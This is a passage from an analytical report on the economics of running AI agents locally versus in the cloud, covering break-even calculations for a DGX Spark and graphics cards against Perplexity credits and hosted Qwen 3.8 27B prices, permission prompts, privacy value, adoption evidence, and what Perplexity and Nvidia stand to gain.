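The cloud model can also be used from the start, rather than only when the local model has trouble. In MinionS, a method from a Stanford research group, a cloud model breaks a question about a long document into small jobs. A local model does each job on a short piece of the document, and the cloud model combines the answers. Saad-Falcon and Narayan (2026), in *From Minions to OpenJarvis*, report that this kept 97.9% of GPT-4o's accuracy at 5.7 times lower cost. A simpler version, in which the two models only exchange messages, kept 87.9% at 30.4 times lower cost.

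GPT-4o is now an old model, and these tests involved answering questions about documents, which is easier to divide up than an open-ended agent task. But the method works around the weaknesses of a small model, because each job is short and has simple instructions. It would suit a folder of 200 contracts better than a program in which every part depends on the others.

A developer's trial in Atomic Object's *A Hybrid Approach to Agentic Development with Local Models* suggests the same. Opus and a local Qwen model each built a small blog site that worked the first time. Opus wrote cleaner code, at an estimated cost of $4.08. The developer concluded that a frontier model could plan the work and a local model could build it. The trial covered only one small project, so it shows only that the approach is worth trying.

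A Portable Computer user can imitate this by hand. They can describe the files to a cloud model without attaching them, ask it for a plan, and then give that plan to the local agent. The plan uses credits only once, when the cloud model has hardly any history to read.

Perplexity's Hybrid Compute for Macs also starts in the cloud, but its purpose is to protect sensitive files. *Perplexity Introduces ‘Hybrid Compute’ for Computer Agent on Apple Silicon Macs* (Voorhees, 2026) reports that software on the Mac looks for sensitive information and asks whether to send that part of the work to a local model. Frontier models handle everything else, so it probably saves few credits.

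### Permission prompts and interruptions

A permission prompt obtains the user's consent but does little to ensure the spending is sensible. The user has to decide whether a cloud model will solve a problem they may not have looked at, without knowing how many credits the answer will take. People who see many such prompts also tend to approve them out of habit, and the prompts then offer little protection.

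Still, without a prompt the agent could spend credits without the user's approval. Tom's Guide points out that a local system is also much less private if it falls back on the cloud without telling the user. The prompt lets the user refuse without paying anything, and a request at an odd moment may be the first sign that the task has gone wrong. The prompt is therefore worth keeping, but it needs to be combined with a spending limit. Anthropic's tool lets developers cap how many times a model may consult its advisor. Portable Computer users can set a cruder limit by leaving auto-refill off and keeping a small credit balance.

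Frequent prompts take up the user's time. If each one takes 30 seconds to read and answer, it uses 33 cents of a $40-an-hour user's time. Two prompts in a task then cost 67 cents, slightly more than Perplexity's estimate for running Opus 5 throughout. Prompts are a bigger problem when an agent works overnight, because one sent at midnight may go unanswered until morning.

It helps to decide before starting whether to approve requests to use a cloud model. For confidential files, the user can tell the agent to finish what it can and list the steps it couldn't do. For other work, a request early in a long task suggests that the whole task belongs in the cloud, since more requests will probably follow. A request near the end for one well-defined step is usually worth approving if the alternative is discarding an otherwise finished job.

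## Finding the break-even point

A DGX Spark that saves its owner $100 a month in credits takes almost six years to pay for itself at the October price of $6,995. If the owner spends $500 a month on credits and can do 70% of that work locally, it takes 20 months. But credits are an expensive way to buy this work. Other companies rent out the same Qwen model for a few cents per task, and compared with their prices, a Spark would have to run nearly 17 hours a day for three years to break even.

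### The formula

The break-even time is the net cost of the machine divided by what it saves each month:

months = (price − resale value) ÷ (monthly credit spending × share replaced − electricity)

| Term | What it covers | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Price | The machine, sales tax and any parts it needs | The seller's quote |
| Resale value | What the owner could sell the machine for at the break-even date | A guess, with zero as the cautious one |
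| Monthly credit spending | Credits bought at a cent each, leaving out any that come with the plan | Several months of the account's usage page |
| Share replaced | The part of that spending that stops once the machine arrives | A trial with real tasks |
| Electricity | Power for working and idle hours | Watts × hours × the local price |

The share replaced is the easiest term to overestimate, because local tasks that need cloud help or a rerun still use credits. The Pro subscription doesn't appear in the formula because someone who buys credits already pays for it.

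### Three cases

Nvidia's shop listed the Spark at $4,699 in August, so the table gives results for that price as well as the current one. It assumes no resale value. The last column adds electricity at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, assuming the Spark is always on and draws 40 watts when idle. That costs about $7 a month for the lighter user and $10 for the heavier one.

| Case | Credits saved a month | Months at $4,699 | Months at $6,995 | Months at $6,995, with electricity |
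|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already owns a suitable card | Any amount | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Spends $100, replaces all of it | $100 | 47 | 70 | 75 |
| Spends $500, replaces 70% | $350 | 13 | 20 | 21 |

Someone who already owns an RTX 3090 or 4090 has no new hardware cost to recover. A PC drawing 450 watts uses 9 cents of electricity an hour, so moving one $1 task off the cloud saves enough to pay for eleven hours of local work. Popular AI recommends that these owners use the card they have rather than replace it for this product. The one hidden cost is the card's resale value, which matters only if they would otherwise sell it.

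The $100 buyer has a much weaker case. Few people keep a computer for the six years it would take to break even in a field that moves this fast, and it is optimistic to expect a model that fails about 40% of command-line tasks to replace all of the cloud spending. If the Spark could be resold for half its price, the break-even time would fall to 35 months, excluding electricity. That would require a three-year-old machine to hold its value as well as the Spark has during the memory shortage.

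The heavy user breaks even soon enough to be worth a closer look, provided that one machine can do the work.

### Whether one Spark can keep up

Saving $350 a month means moving 35,000 credits' worth of tasks from the cloud to the local machine. At Perplexity's published price range for complex tasks, that is 37 to 100 tasks a month. At the lower prices Zieminski measured, it is 117 to 350.

Suppose each task uses 520,000 tokens, as in Perplexity's benchmark, including 10,000 of output. *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4 on a single DGX Spark* reports an owner's measurements of how fast the machine handles such a load. Without guessing ahead, the model wrote 11.4 tokens per second, close to HotHardware's figure of 12. With five guesses per pass, it averaged 24.7 over six varied prompts, above the optimistic estimate of 20 used earlier. Reading was slower than expected, at 1,734 tokens per second for a short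 prompt and 853 for a 48,000-token prompt.

At 24 tokens per second, writing takes about seven minutes per task. At an assumed 1,000 tokens per second, reading adds less than a minute if the cache works and about eight and a half minutes if it doesn't. The 350 tasks therefore take between 45 and 90 of the 730 hours in a month, so one Spark is enough.

Reasoning effort could change that. *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things* (Willison, 2026) describes asking the model to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At the default effort, it took 21 minutes and wrote 22,276 tokens of reasoning before 3,223 tokens of drawing. With reasoning off, it finished in 137 seconds but drew a worse bicycle. On Artificial Analysis's tests, the model wrote about 110,000 tokens per task at the highest effort. At that length, 350 tasks would take about 450 hours with guessing. Without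 it, they would take about 940 hours, which is longer than a month.

The break-even point also depends on how long the user waits. Pedal Assist Coding reports that Qwen 3.8, running on a Mac Studio, took 15 to 20 times as long as Claude Sonnet on some work. The wait adds no cost if the user is busy with something else. But if they value their time at $40 an hour and sit watching an eight-minute task, that time is worth more than $5, which is more than many of these tasks cost in credits.

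### How the result changes

The break-even time is the price divided by the monthly saving. The table uses a hypothetical price of $1,000 for a used RTX 3090 that goes into a PC the buyer already owns, and it leaves out electricity and resale.

| Credits saved a month | Used RTX 3090, $1,000 | 64 GB version, $4,999 | Spark, $6,995 | Dell, $7,901 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 20 | 100 | 140 | 158 |
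| $100 | 10 | 50 | 70 | 79 |
| $200 | 5 | 25 | 35 | 40 |
| $350 | 3 | 14 | 20 | 23 |

To recover the purchase price within three years, a buyer has to save about $194 a month with a $6,995 Spark, or $28 with the used card. The sample month's $80 is enough for the card but not for the Spark.

For the heavy user, break-even takes 20 months if local work replaces 70% of the $500, 28 months if it replaces half, and 47 months if it replaces 30%. Time spent checking and repairing local results can delay break-even even more. In the earlier example, each local report took an average of five extra minutes, worth $3.33. If the $350 of replaced spending covers 37 reports at $9.50 each, the extra time is worth $123 a month, and break-even takes 31 months instead of 20. If it covers 100 reports at $3.50 each, the extra time is worth $333 a month, which reduces the saving to $17 a month and extends break-even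 to 34 years.

Utilisation affects the break-even point by determining how much credit spending the machine can replace. The next table assumes each task takes 15.5 minutes, the time without a working cache.

| Utilisation | Tasks a month | Months at $1 per task | Months at $3.50 per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 | 247 | 70 |
| 2% | 57 | 123 | 35 |
| 5% | 142 | 49 | 14 |
| 10% | 283 | 25 | 7 |

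A Spark can pay for itself in saved credits even if it is idle 90% of the time. The difficulty is having 283 tasks a month that a 27-billion-parameter model can finish.

The break-even formula doesn't include speed. In *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B optimizations on single Spark*, a mixture-of-experts model generated code at 85 to 101 tokens per second, compared with 38 to 40 for a dense 27-billion-parameter Qwen. The faster model would save the heavy user some hours but no additional credits on the same work.

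### Renting the same model

All of these calculations compare a small model at home with frontier models in the cloud, so much of the saving could come from using a smaller model rather than from owning the hardware. Comparing the cost of the Spark with the price of renting Qwen 3.8 27B would show how much owning the hardware saves.

OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, listed 23 providers on its page for Qwen 3.8 27B in late November. They charged between 3.5 and 99 cents per million tokens read and between 45 cents and $3.20 per million written. After caching discounts, customers paid an average, weighted by each provider's share of the traffic, of about 7 cents per million tokens read and $2.08 per million written. All but two of the providers were faster than the Spark's 24 tokens per second.

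If a $6,995 Spark wrote at that speed without a break for three years, the hardware alone would cost $3.08 per million tokens. That is already more than the hosted price for writing, though hosted customers pay for reading too, so it is fairer to compare whole tasks. A task that reads 510,000 tokens and writes 10,000 costs

0.51 × $0.068 + 0.01 × $2.08 ≈ $0.055

at the average hosted prices. On the Spark, with a working cache, it uses about 0.6 cents of electricity. Each local task therefore saves about 4.9 cents, and the machine has to finish 142,000 tasks to recover its price. Working without a pause, it would need about two years and one month. At the heavy user's 350 tasks a month, it would need 34 years.

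Real tasks may cost more than 5.5 cents. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs Qwen3.5 35B A3B* gives 26 cents for an average benchmark task at low reasoning effort, and Vals AI recorded 68 cents for command-line work. At 26 cents each, 350 tasks a month would cost $91, and the Spark would break even in about six and a half years. But if tasks cost more because the model writes more, they also take longer to run on the Spark.

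Even with a larger workload, the Spark would take many years to break even. Qubrid AI's *Qwen3.8-27B API* (2026) prices 50 million tokens read and 10 million written at $63.50 a month without caching. Qubrid sells this service and charges more for output than any provider on OpenRouter's list. A Spark would need about 130 hours, or 18% of the month, to process the same volume. After electricity costs, it would break even in ten years against Qubrid's price and 32 years against OpenRouter's average.

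Some providers charge less for slow delivery. Doubleword charges $0.25 and $1.50 per million tokens for results within 24 hours, compared with $0.45 and $3.00 for immediate results. The slower service suits jobs like labeling a thousand separate emails, but not an agent's work, because each step depends on the last and a twenty-step task could take twenty days.

### Flat-rate plans and free harnesses

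A hosted model still needs a harness, and free ones exist. Willison connected Pi, one of two harnesses that Perplexity tested against its own, to Qwen 3.8 27B running on a Spark. The agent correctly explained how the login system in a real codebase worked, then wrote and tested a small program to convert file formats. None of this required a Perplexity account. But Willison found the model, at 15 to 30 tokens per second, too slow to replace hosted ones for everyday work.

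The table compares the monthly cost of 100 complex tasks, with the hardware's price spread over three years and no resale value. Perplexity's cloud agent uses stronger models than the other options.

| Arrangement | Monthly cost |
|---|---|
| Perplexity's cloud agent, at $3.50 per task, with Pro | $370 |
| Perplexity's cloud agent, at $1 per task, with Pro | $120 |
| Portable Computer on a new Spark, with Pro | $221 |
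| Free harness on a new Spark | $201 |
| Portable Computer on a used $1,000 card, with Pro | $49 |
| Free harness on a used $1,000 card | $29 |
| Portable Computer on a card already owned, with Pro | $21 |
| Free harness with the hosted model | $6 |
| Free harness on a card already owned | $1 |

Dropping Perplexity saves $240 a year, but the user gives up PPLX 27B, the ready-made connectors and the sandbox, and has to keep the set-up working. If the user's time is worth $40 an hour, anyone who spends more than half an hour a month on maintenance would do better to pay Perplexity's $20 monthly fee. Programmers who enjoy maintenance may not count that time as an expense.

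The cheapest option for someone without a card is a free harness with a hosted model, which requires no hardware purchase. Its main drawback is that files leave the machine. Perplexity's tests also suggest that Pi finishes somewhat less work than Portable Computer with the same model, especially on web research. But even if every task needed two attempts, the bill would be about $11.

Several AI companies also sell agents for a flat monthly fee with a usage limit. If a $200 plan covered everything the heavy user does, switching to it would save $300 a month immediately, with no machine to buy. If the Spark then replaced the whole plan, it would break even in 35 months, or in 29 years if the plan cost $20. Replacing only part of a flat-rate plan saves nothing unless the user can move to a cheaper tier, because the fee doesn't depend on usage. A buyer should check how much work the limit allows,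 since an agent can use as much in an afternoon as a chatbot user would in a week.

### Published studies and common mistakes

Published break-even times range from less than a week to 24 years. Most of this spread comes from a few assumptions, which buyers can also get wrong in their own estimates.

Break-even estimates are most commonly based on constant use. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues, 2025) compared nine open-weight models with leading commercial services. It added up the hardware and electricity costs for each local model, then calculated the cost of buying as many tokens as the hardware could produce during a month of working days. Small models on a $2,000 RTX 5090 broke even in 0.3 to 3 months, and the largest models took up to 69 months.

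Pan and colleagues recommend the small models to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month. But they assume about 127 million when they calculate the break-even time for one of these models, EXAONE 4.0 32B. For a firm that uses 10 million, the comparable GPT-5 bill falls from about $900 a month to $71, and the break-even time rises from 2.3 months to about 29.

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) criticises that assumption and measures its effect by running three models on rented H100 data-centre GPUs at 1 to 200 requests per second. At full load, a small Llama model cost 31 cents per million output tokens. At one request per second, the same model on the same GPU cost $7.60, or 24 times as much. Caching was off in these tests, so a well-tuned server would cost less, but one request per second is far more than any home user would send. If each of the heavy user's 350 tasks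 takes 20 steps, the machine gets a request about every six minutes.

Studies of larger systems differ for the same reason. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs ran a benchmark for 19 cents that cost $4.89 in the cloud, and that owned hardware has a cost advantage of 2 to 26 times, depending on the model. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) instead concludes that a single GPU running all month can't pay for itself on token prices alone. To match a hosted price of 60 cents per million tokens, it would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month, well above its measured capacity. Owned hardware compares better when it serves many people at once. GEICO's *When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive* likens running your own model to renting a car, which makes sense for a two-week trip but not for one run to the grocery store.

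Comparing a local model with a more capable cloud model can make the break-even time look even shorter. Knoop and Holtmann (2026), in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs*, tested four open-weight models on Nvidia's consumer cards. At 30 million tokens a day, their $2,000 RTX 5090 broke even in 4 days against Claude Opus 4.5 and in 292 days against GPT-5 nano. The second figure is the relevant one, because they consider GPT-5 nano, a cheap model, similar in ability to the local ones. At 1 million tokens a day, they estimate that breaking even with GPT-5 nano would take 8,772 days, or 24 years. The heavy user's tasks use between 0.6 and 6 million tokens a day, and the card has often sold for far more than $2,000.

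Vercel makes the same objection to most comparisons. It argues that a team that has already chosen an open-weight model should compare the cost of its own hardware with the hosted price of that model, because it could switch from a frontier model to the hosted open-weight one without buying hardware. Vercel has an interest in this conclusion because it sells access to hosted models, but the argument is sound.

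A break-even estimate can understate or overstate the cloud cost, depending on how it treats prompt tokens. An agent reads about 50 tokens for each one it writes, so counting only output leaves out most of the cost. At the median list prices on OpenRouter (15 cents per million tokens read and $2.20 per million written), reading makes up 78% of the cost of the example task. But input is much cheaper than output, so assuming too large a share of output overstates the cloud price. Pan and colleagues assume that two-thirds of the tokens are output, which gives GPT-5 an average price of $7.08 per million. With an agent's mix of 98% input, the average is $1.43. Knoop and Holtmann assume equal amounts of input and output, which also makes the local machine look better than it should for agent work.

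Caching lowers the cloud bill further. In Qubrid AI's example, an agent sends the same 40,000 tokens of instructions twelve times in one session. Sending them costs 28 cents in total at full price and 7 cents with caching.

The subscription fee matters when the alternative is a hosted model with a free harness. Someone who owns a suitable card and runs 350 tasks a month would save about $17 compared with the hosted price, after electricity. The Pro fee is $20, so Portable Computer would leave that person about $3 a month worse off than renting.

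Falling cloud prices are harder to account for. On 15 August, the day after Qwen 3.8 27B was released, OpenRouter listed it from a single provider at $0.45 per million input tokens and $3.20 per million output tokens. By late November, the median list price was two-thirds lower for input and almost a third lower for output. The price of a Perplexity credit hasn't changed, but better or cheaper models could reduce the number of credits a task needs.

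If the monthly saving starts at S and shrinks by a fraction d each month, the total saved after n months is

S × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ) ÷ d.

If the monthly saving fell by 3% each month, the heavy user would need 30 months instead of 20 to recover $6,995. A buyer who starts out saving $100 a month would never save more than about $3,300 in total ($100 ÷ 0.03), which is less than even the old price of $4,699.

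### What privacy or offline use would have to be worth

A Spark that loses money may still be a reasonable purchase for someone who needs to keep files at home. Over three years, the monthly value of privacy has to be at least

(price − resale value) ÷ 36 + electricity − credits saved.

If local work replaces three-quarters of the sample month's $80 bill, it saves $60. The Spark costs $194 a month plus $7 for electricity, so to break even, its owner must value privacy at $141 a month, or about $5,100 over the three years. Reselling the machine for half its price would lower that to $44 a month. For the 64 GB version, the figure is $86 a month without resale. A used RTX 3090 in an existing PC pays for itself in about 17 months, so its owner gets the privacy at no extra cost.

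If this person would otherwise rent the same model for about $2 a month, privacy has to be worth $199 a month to justify the Spark, or $27 to justify the card. Either way, someone who mainly wants privacy should look at a graphics card first.

One way to judge the $141 a month is as an insurance premium of about $1,700 a year. For an owner who would lose $100,000 in a leak of client files, the premium is worth paying if the machine lowers the yearly chance of a leak by at least 1.7 percentage points. Few people can estimate that chance precisely. It also depends on how well the owner protects the machine, which now holds the files and runs an agent that can open them.

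The calculation is very different for an accountant or a doctor whose rules forbid sending files to a cloud model. They have no credits to save, and without a local agent they would do the work by hand. A Spark with a Pro subscription costs $221 a month, so to break even it has to save about five and a half hours of work a month at $40 an hour, or a little over two hours at $100 an hour. Many offices could save that much time on sorting and form-filling, although the time spent checking the agent's work has to be subtracted.

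Offline use is worth less to most people. The Spark is a desktop machine that needs mains power, so it's little help on a plane. Web searches and online connectors also stop working without a connection. The Spark would suit a ship, a remote site or an office with poor internet. At $40 an hour, the sample user would have to avoid about three and a half hours of lost work every month to cover the $141.

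Confidential tasks that the local model can't finish go back to being manual work, and the hours they take belong in the sum.

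## Judging whether agent work is moving to local machines, and who gains

Local agents now work and save some people money, but the available figures don't show agent work leaving the cloud. Perplexity's annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) roughly doubled between April and November 2026, mostly because of services that run in data centres. If agent work does shift to local machines, Nvidia is the most likely to gain, because it earns the same from a machine however much it is used. Perplexity could gain or lose, depending on how much profit it makes on each credit.

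### Possible, cheaper and moving

Perplexity showed in August that local agents are possible by demonstrating one doing useful work on hardware people can buy. Independent tests of Qwen 3.8 27B support this for short jobs that are easy to check. Showing that local agents are also cheaper is harder, because it takes a cloud bill, a hardware price and a success rate for the same tasks. They are cheaper for people who already own a suitable card and for some heavy buyers of credits, but mostly not when the alternative is renting the same model.

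Showing that agent work is moving to local machines requires measuring the local share of that work at least twice. A rising number of local users isn't enough, because cloud use is rising too. If cloud agents went from 1,000 tasks a day to 2,000, and local agents from 10 to 60, the local share would almost triple, from 1% to 2.9%, but the cloud would have gained twenty times as many tasks.

Some local tasks would never have run in the cloud. Someone who has an agent relabel ten years of files overnight only because it's free takes no business away from anyone. A drop in credit purchases after people install Portable Computer would be better evidence that local work is replacing cloud work than local use alone.

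The result also depends on whether work is measured in tasks or credits. In the sample month of 32 tasks, the 20 light ones make up 63% of the tasks but only 16% to 33% of the credits, depending on whose prices apply. Perplexity would therefore keep most of its credit revenue even if all the light tasks moved to local machines.

### What the adoption figures count

Neither Sacra's profile *Perplexity* nor Nvidia's September announcement gives a user count for Portable Computer. Sacra, a firm that estimates private companies' finances, reports more than 100 million monthly users of Perplexity's search and agent tools. Nvidia describes the rival agent Hermes as "used by millions" and credits OpenClaw with more than 380,000 GitHub stars, though a star is little more than a bookmark. Nvidia's announcement also gives no sales figure for the DGX Spark.

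Even the numbers for Hermes and OpenClaw are weak evidence of where the models run. Saad-Falcon and Narayan, the Stanford researchers behind MinionS, write that both programs built their large user bases on cloud models. They say that in almost every personal agent, only a thin layer of control software runs on the user's machine. Millions of people can therefore run an agent at home while nearly all of its computing happens in a data centre.

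Spark sales would be hard to interpret too, because programmers and researchers also buy the machine to train and test models. Asus had sold out of its version by late November, but a memory shortage can cause that without any rise in demand.

Perplexity's revenue is an indirect clue to whether agent work is moving to local machines. *Perplexity Computer vs Claude Cowork* (Jan-Erik Asplund, 2026) cites Sacra's April estimate of $500 million a year. Outlook Business gives a figure of more than $750 million for August, citing a Reuters report based on The Information, and Sacra's November estimate is $1 billion. These figures imply growth of about 11% a month before Portable Computer came out and about 10% a month afterwards.

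The revenue estimates show no visible drop, but only a large one would be detectable. The heavy user in the break-even calculation moves $350 of credits a month, or $4,200 a year, to a local machine. About 2,400 such users would lower a $1 billion revenue figure by 1%, and the estimates aren't accurate to within 1%. The Next Web's *Nvidia is in talks to back Perplexity at more than $30bn* notes that they come from investor briefings and secondary reporting, and that Perplexity has disclosed no audited figures.

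If anything, the spring figures favour the cloud. Asplund reports that Perplexity's revenue jumped 50% in March, after the launch of Perplexity Computer, and attributes the success to an agent that did what OpenClaw did with nothing for the user to install or maintain.

Suppliers are preparing for more local work. On Windows, Hermes can now detect an Nvidia graphics card, choose a model that fits it and set everything up in one click. OpenClaw's Windows app also has a simplified set-up. AI Beat (2026), a small technology blog, counted more than 30 planned laptops and about ten desktops with Nvidia's RTX Spark chip. Someone who buys one of those laptops for ordinary use can also run local agents on it, provided it has enough memory. Local agents seem more likely to become widely used this way than through people buying a $6,995 desktop for one program.

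### How many questions a local model can answer

The case for a shift rests mainly on how fast small models have improved. In its Intelligence per Watt project, the Stanford group tested over twenty local models on more than a million queries, drawn from real chats and from tests of knowledge and reasoning. For 88.7% of the queries, at least one model answered correctly. Each model used at most 20 billion parameters per token, fewer than Portable Computer's dense model, which uses all 27 billion of its parameters.

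The 88.7% is too high a forecast for any real machine, because it counts a query as answered if any one of the models got it right, and nobody knows beforehand which model that will be. The retrospective also gives a figure of 71.3% for 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. It describes this figure in one passage as the coverage of the best single local model, and in another as the rate at which the best local models win against frontier models. If the first description is right, 71.3% is the more useful number for a program like Portable Computer, which runs one local model at a time on Windows.

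Both figures are for single-turn queries, which have one question and one answer. An agent has to get a series of steps right. If each step succeeded 88.7% of the time and no mistake could be repaired, a twenty-step task would succeed only 9% of the time (0.887 to the twentieth power). Finishing nine in ten such tasks would require a success rate of about 99.5% per step. This calculation greatly understates how often real agents would succeed, because an agent can retry a failed command, and opening a file is easier than answering an exam question. But it explains how a model can do well in a chat and still fail at long jobs. Saad-Falcon and Narayan judge that local models can handle nearly all chat and simple retrieval, while coding and browser work still favour the cloud.

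They also estimate that open-weight models trail frontier models by 6 to 12 months on most personal tasks. How this lag affects the share of work done locally depends on whether people's demands keep rising. Sorting a mailbox will be no harder next year, so once a local model can do it reliably, the task can stay local permanently. But a programmer who wants the best available help will still want the newest frontier model, however good local models have become.

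Metered billing, like better models, encourages people to move work to local machines. Asplund notes that credits put no ceiling on what a subscriber can spend, and Perplexity had already cut its Pro plan from unlimited searches to 200 a day, with 20 Deep Research reports a month. Saad-Falcon and Narayan argue that total use is growing faster than cloud capacity can absorb, which would eventually raise prices or tighten limits. There is little sign of this so far, at least for small models. The hosted price of Qwen 3.8 27B, for example, fell between August and November.

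### Why data centres need fewer chips

The Stanford figures also provide the main argument against a shift. On the same workload, the local chips were 1.4 to 7.4 times less efficient than the cloud ones. Saad-Falcon and Narayan reply that sending easy queries to local models and hard ones to the cloud still cuts energy, computing and cost by 60% to 80%, compared with a cloud system that handles requests in batches. They attribute most of that to moving the easy queries off the cloud models. But a small model can also run in a data centre, on the more efficient chips, so much of the saving probably comes from using a smaller model rather than from running it locally.

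Data centres have two advantages over a home machine, and the larger one is batching, which gets a token for every waiting request out of a single reading of the model's parameters. According to Saad-Falcon and Narayan, memory on data-centre chips delivers 4.8 to 8 TB per second, compared with the Spark's 273 GB. If a Spark runs the 23.4 GB version of Qwen 3.8 27B for one person and the fastest of those chips runs it for 64, the limits are

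273 ÷ 23.4 × 1 ≈ 11.7 tokens per second, and

8,000 ÷ 23.4 × 64 ≈ 21,900 tokens per second.

The second is almost 1,900 times the first. Real servers fall well short of this limit because they also have to read each user's context, and the calculations themselves start to take significant time. But if the chip and its share of the building cost fifty times as much as a Spark, and it reached only a tenth of the limit, its hardware cost per token would still be about a quarter of the Spark's.

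Sharing also keeps the chips busy. Suppose 1,000 people each need a machine for 10% of the day, at independent times. On average 100 of them are working at once, with a standard deviation of

√(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 9.5,

so about 130 shared machines would almost always be enough. People do tend to work at the same hours. If all the use fell within the same eight hours, each person would need a machine 30% of that time, and the pool would have to grow to about 343. That is still roughly a third of the 1,000 machines they would need at home, before any batching.

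A memory shortage makes this difference more expensive. A thousand owners of 128 GB Sparks have 128 TB of memory between them, and use part of it to store a thousand copies of the same model. A shared pool of 343 machines would need about 8 TB for its copies, plus memory for active users' contexts. Data centres also pay more for memory, but they spread the cost over many more users. This may partly explain why the Spark's price rose by 49% in the autumn while hosted prices for the model it runs fell.

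Model design might eventually narrow the gap. Saad-Falcon and Narayan expect models for local use to become dense, because a single user leaves most of the experts in a mixture-of-experts model idle. But mixture-of-experts models run several times faster on the Spark, because the Spark has plenty of memory and little bandwidth. The argument for dense models is stronger on a 24 GB graphics card, where idle experts take up scarce memory.

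Privacy may also become a weaker reason to stay local. According to AI Beat, Apple's Private Cloud Compute sends work to Apple's servers and provides cryptographic evidence about how they handle the data. The Stanford group built a version of its method on Nvidia's H100 chips and reports that even the cloud provider's administrators can't read the text. A firm whose rules forbid any upload would still need a local machine, but one that only wants to keep outsiders from reading its files could use one of these cloud systems instead.

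### Other ways to divide the work

Perplexity has divided work between local machines and the cloud in several ways. Personal Computer, its earlier product for the Mac mini, already combined the two. At the Computex trade show in June 2026, the company announced a system in which a small model on the device sorts each step of a task by how sensitive the data is and how much computing the step needs. Sensitive steps stay on the device however hard they are, and difficult steps with public data go to the cloud. AI Beat reports that the system makes these decisions without asking the user.

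| Design | Where the work starts | What moves it |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity's June routing system | A small local model sorts each step | Sensitivity and difficulty, without a prompt |
| Portable Computer | On the user's machine | The local model struggles and the user agrees |
| Hybrid Compute for Macs | In the cloud | The software finds sensitive material and asks |
| Hermes and OpenClaw | Wherever the chosen model runs | The user's own settings |

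Automatic sorting saves the user from answering prompts, but its errors are harder to notice. If the small model fails to recognise a contract as confidential, the text goes to the cloud before anyone can object. Portable Computer's default is safer for private files, but the local model attempts every task first, including those that a quick check would have sent to the cloud.

OpenJarvis, the Stanford group's free software for personal agents, uses the cloud differently. A frontier model analyzes records of the local agent's work for patterns in its failures, then proposes changes to the prompts, tools and other settings. The software keeps a change only if results on a separate set of tasks don't get worse. After that, the improved agent can run entirely on the user's machine. The user pays for the frontier model during tuning rather than at every difficult step, which makes sense for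 a job that recurs hundreds of times. The records may well contain private text, though, so for anyone with confidential files, tuning the agent on other material is safer.

Hermes is the more immediate competitor. It is free, remembers information between sessions and writes its own reusable skills. It did worse than Portable Computer with the same model in Perplexity's tests, but those predate the one-click set-up. Nuñez reported that Perplexity presented easy installation as a central advantage at the August briefing, because assembling a local system had been "really painful". Nine days later Nvidia was promoting easier installation for Hermes and OpenClaw as well. The remaining reasons to pay for a $20 subscription are the quality of the harness, the connectors and the further-trained model.

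### What Perplexity gives up

Before buying a Spark, the heavy user pays Perplexity $500 for credits and $20 for Pro, a total of $520 a month. Once 70% of the work is done locally, Perplexity collects $170, which is 67% less, but it also stops paying for the models that did that work. At a hypothetical profit margin of 30% on credits, its profit falls by $105 a month. At a 60% margin it falls by $210, and if Perplexity sells credits at cost, its profit doesn't change.

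New subscribers could make up for this. A Pro subscriber who runs the agent only on local hardware brings in $20 a month and costs Perplexity little beyond searches and support. It would take at least six such subscribers to replace the profit lost on one heavy user at the 30% margin, and at least eleven at 60%. Portable Computer therefore makes more sense for Perplexity if it attracts customers who would never have bought many credits, such as owners of gaming PCs and firms that can't upload their files. Sacra says Perplexity designed its split between local and cloud work partly to win regulated businesses. Nuñez listed both enterprise plans as eligible for Portable Computer at launch, though the September release notes leave that in doubt.

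A Max subscriber pays $200 a month whether or not they use the 10,000 included credits, so Perplexity saves money on each task they run locally instead of with those credits. But the subscriber may notice they need fewer credits and move down to Pro, which would reduce Perplexity's revenue by $180 a month.

A contract with Microsoft might limit the savings. Sacra puts it at $750 million over three years for access to models through Microsoft's cloud. If the contract commits Perplexity to a minimum payment, moving work to users' machines saves money only when Perplexity's cloud use is above that minimum. Its use may well be above it, since revenue has more than quadrupled since the end of 2025.

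Perplexity also has a strategic reason to want a local product, because it buys frontier models from companies that sell competing agents. Those suppliers can't raise the price of work that an open-weight model does on the customer's own hardware. Asplund observes that rivals have usually copied Perplexity's innovations within 6 to 12 months, and a local model gives little protection against that, since Hermes can run the same one.

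### What Nvidia gains

Nvidia's interest is simpler, because it sells the hardware. A Spark at $6,995 costs the buyer as much as 29 years of Perplexity Pro, though Nvidia has to cover memory and manufacturing out of that. It also benefits from the inefficiency of private ownership. If 1,000 people each buy a machine and use it 10% of the time, Nvidia sells far more hardware than a data centre would need for the same work. Its director of developer technology therefore had a commercial interest when he told journalists in August that local AI had "reached an inflection point".

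Nvidia also doesn't need Perplexity in particular to succeed. Hermes, OpenClaw and Portable Computer all give people a reason to buy a graphics card with plenty of memory, and Nvidia promotes all three. It also offers free software called PAIR that spreads local AI work across the idle PCs in a home. That could reduce the need for new hardware, but few of those PCs will have the 24 GB card that Portable Computer requires.

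Nvidia also owns part of Perplexity, and in August The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported talks about a further investment, in a round worth billions of dollars. The talks also covered licensing Perplexity's technology and, according to SiliconANGLE, possibly hiring key employees. No deal appears to have been completed. In early December Sacra still listed the September 2025 round, at a $20 billion valuation, as Perplexity's latest. The talks may not have failed, since The Next Web notes that earlier reports of Perplexity's funding took months to become confirmed figures.

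Spark sales are very unlikely to be the main reason for an investment on that scale, since a hypothetical $1 billion stake equals the retail price of about 143,000 Sparks. Perplexity matters more to Nvidia as a customer for data-centre hardware, and it was among the first named buyers of Nvidia's Vera processor. The Next Web reports that Nvidia's equity commitments passed $40 billion in 2026, nearly all of them to companies that buy its chips, and that critics see Nvidia as financing its own orders. That criticism applies less to Portable Computer, because users pay for the hardware themselves.

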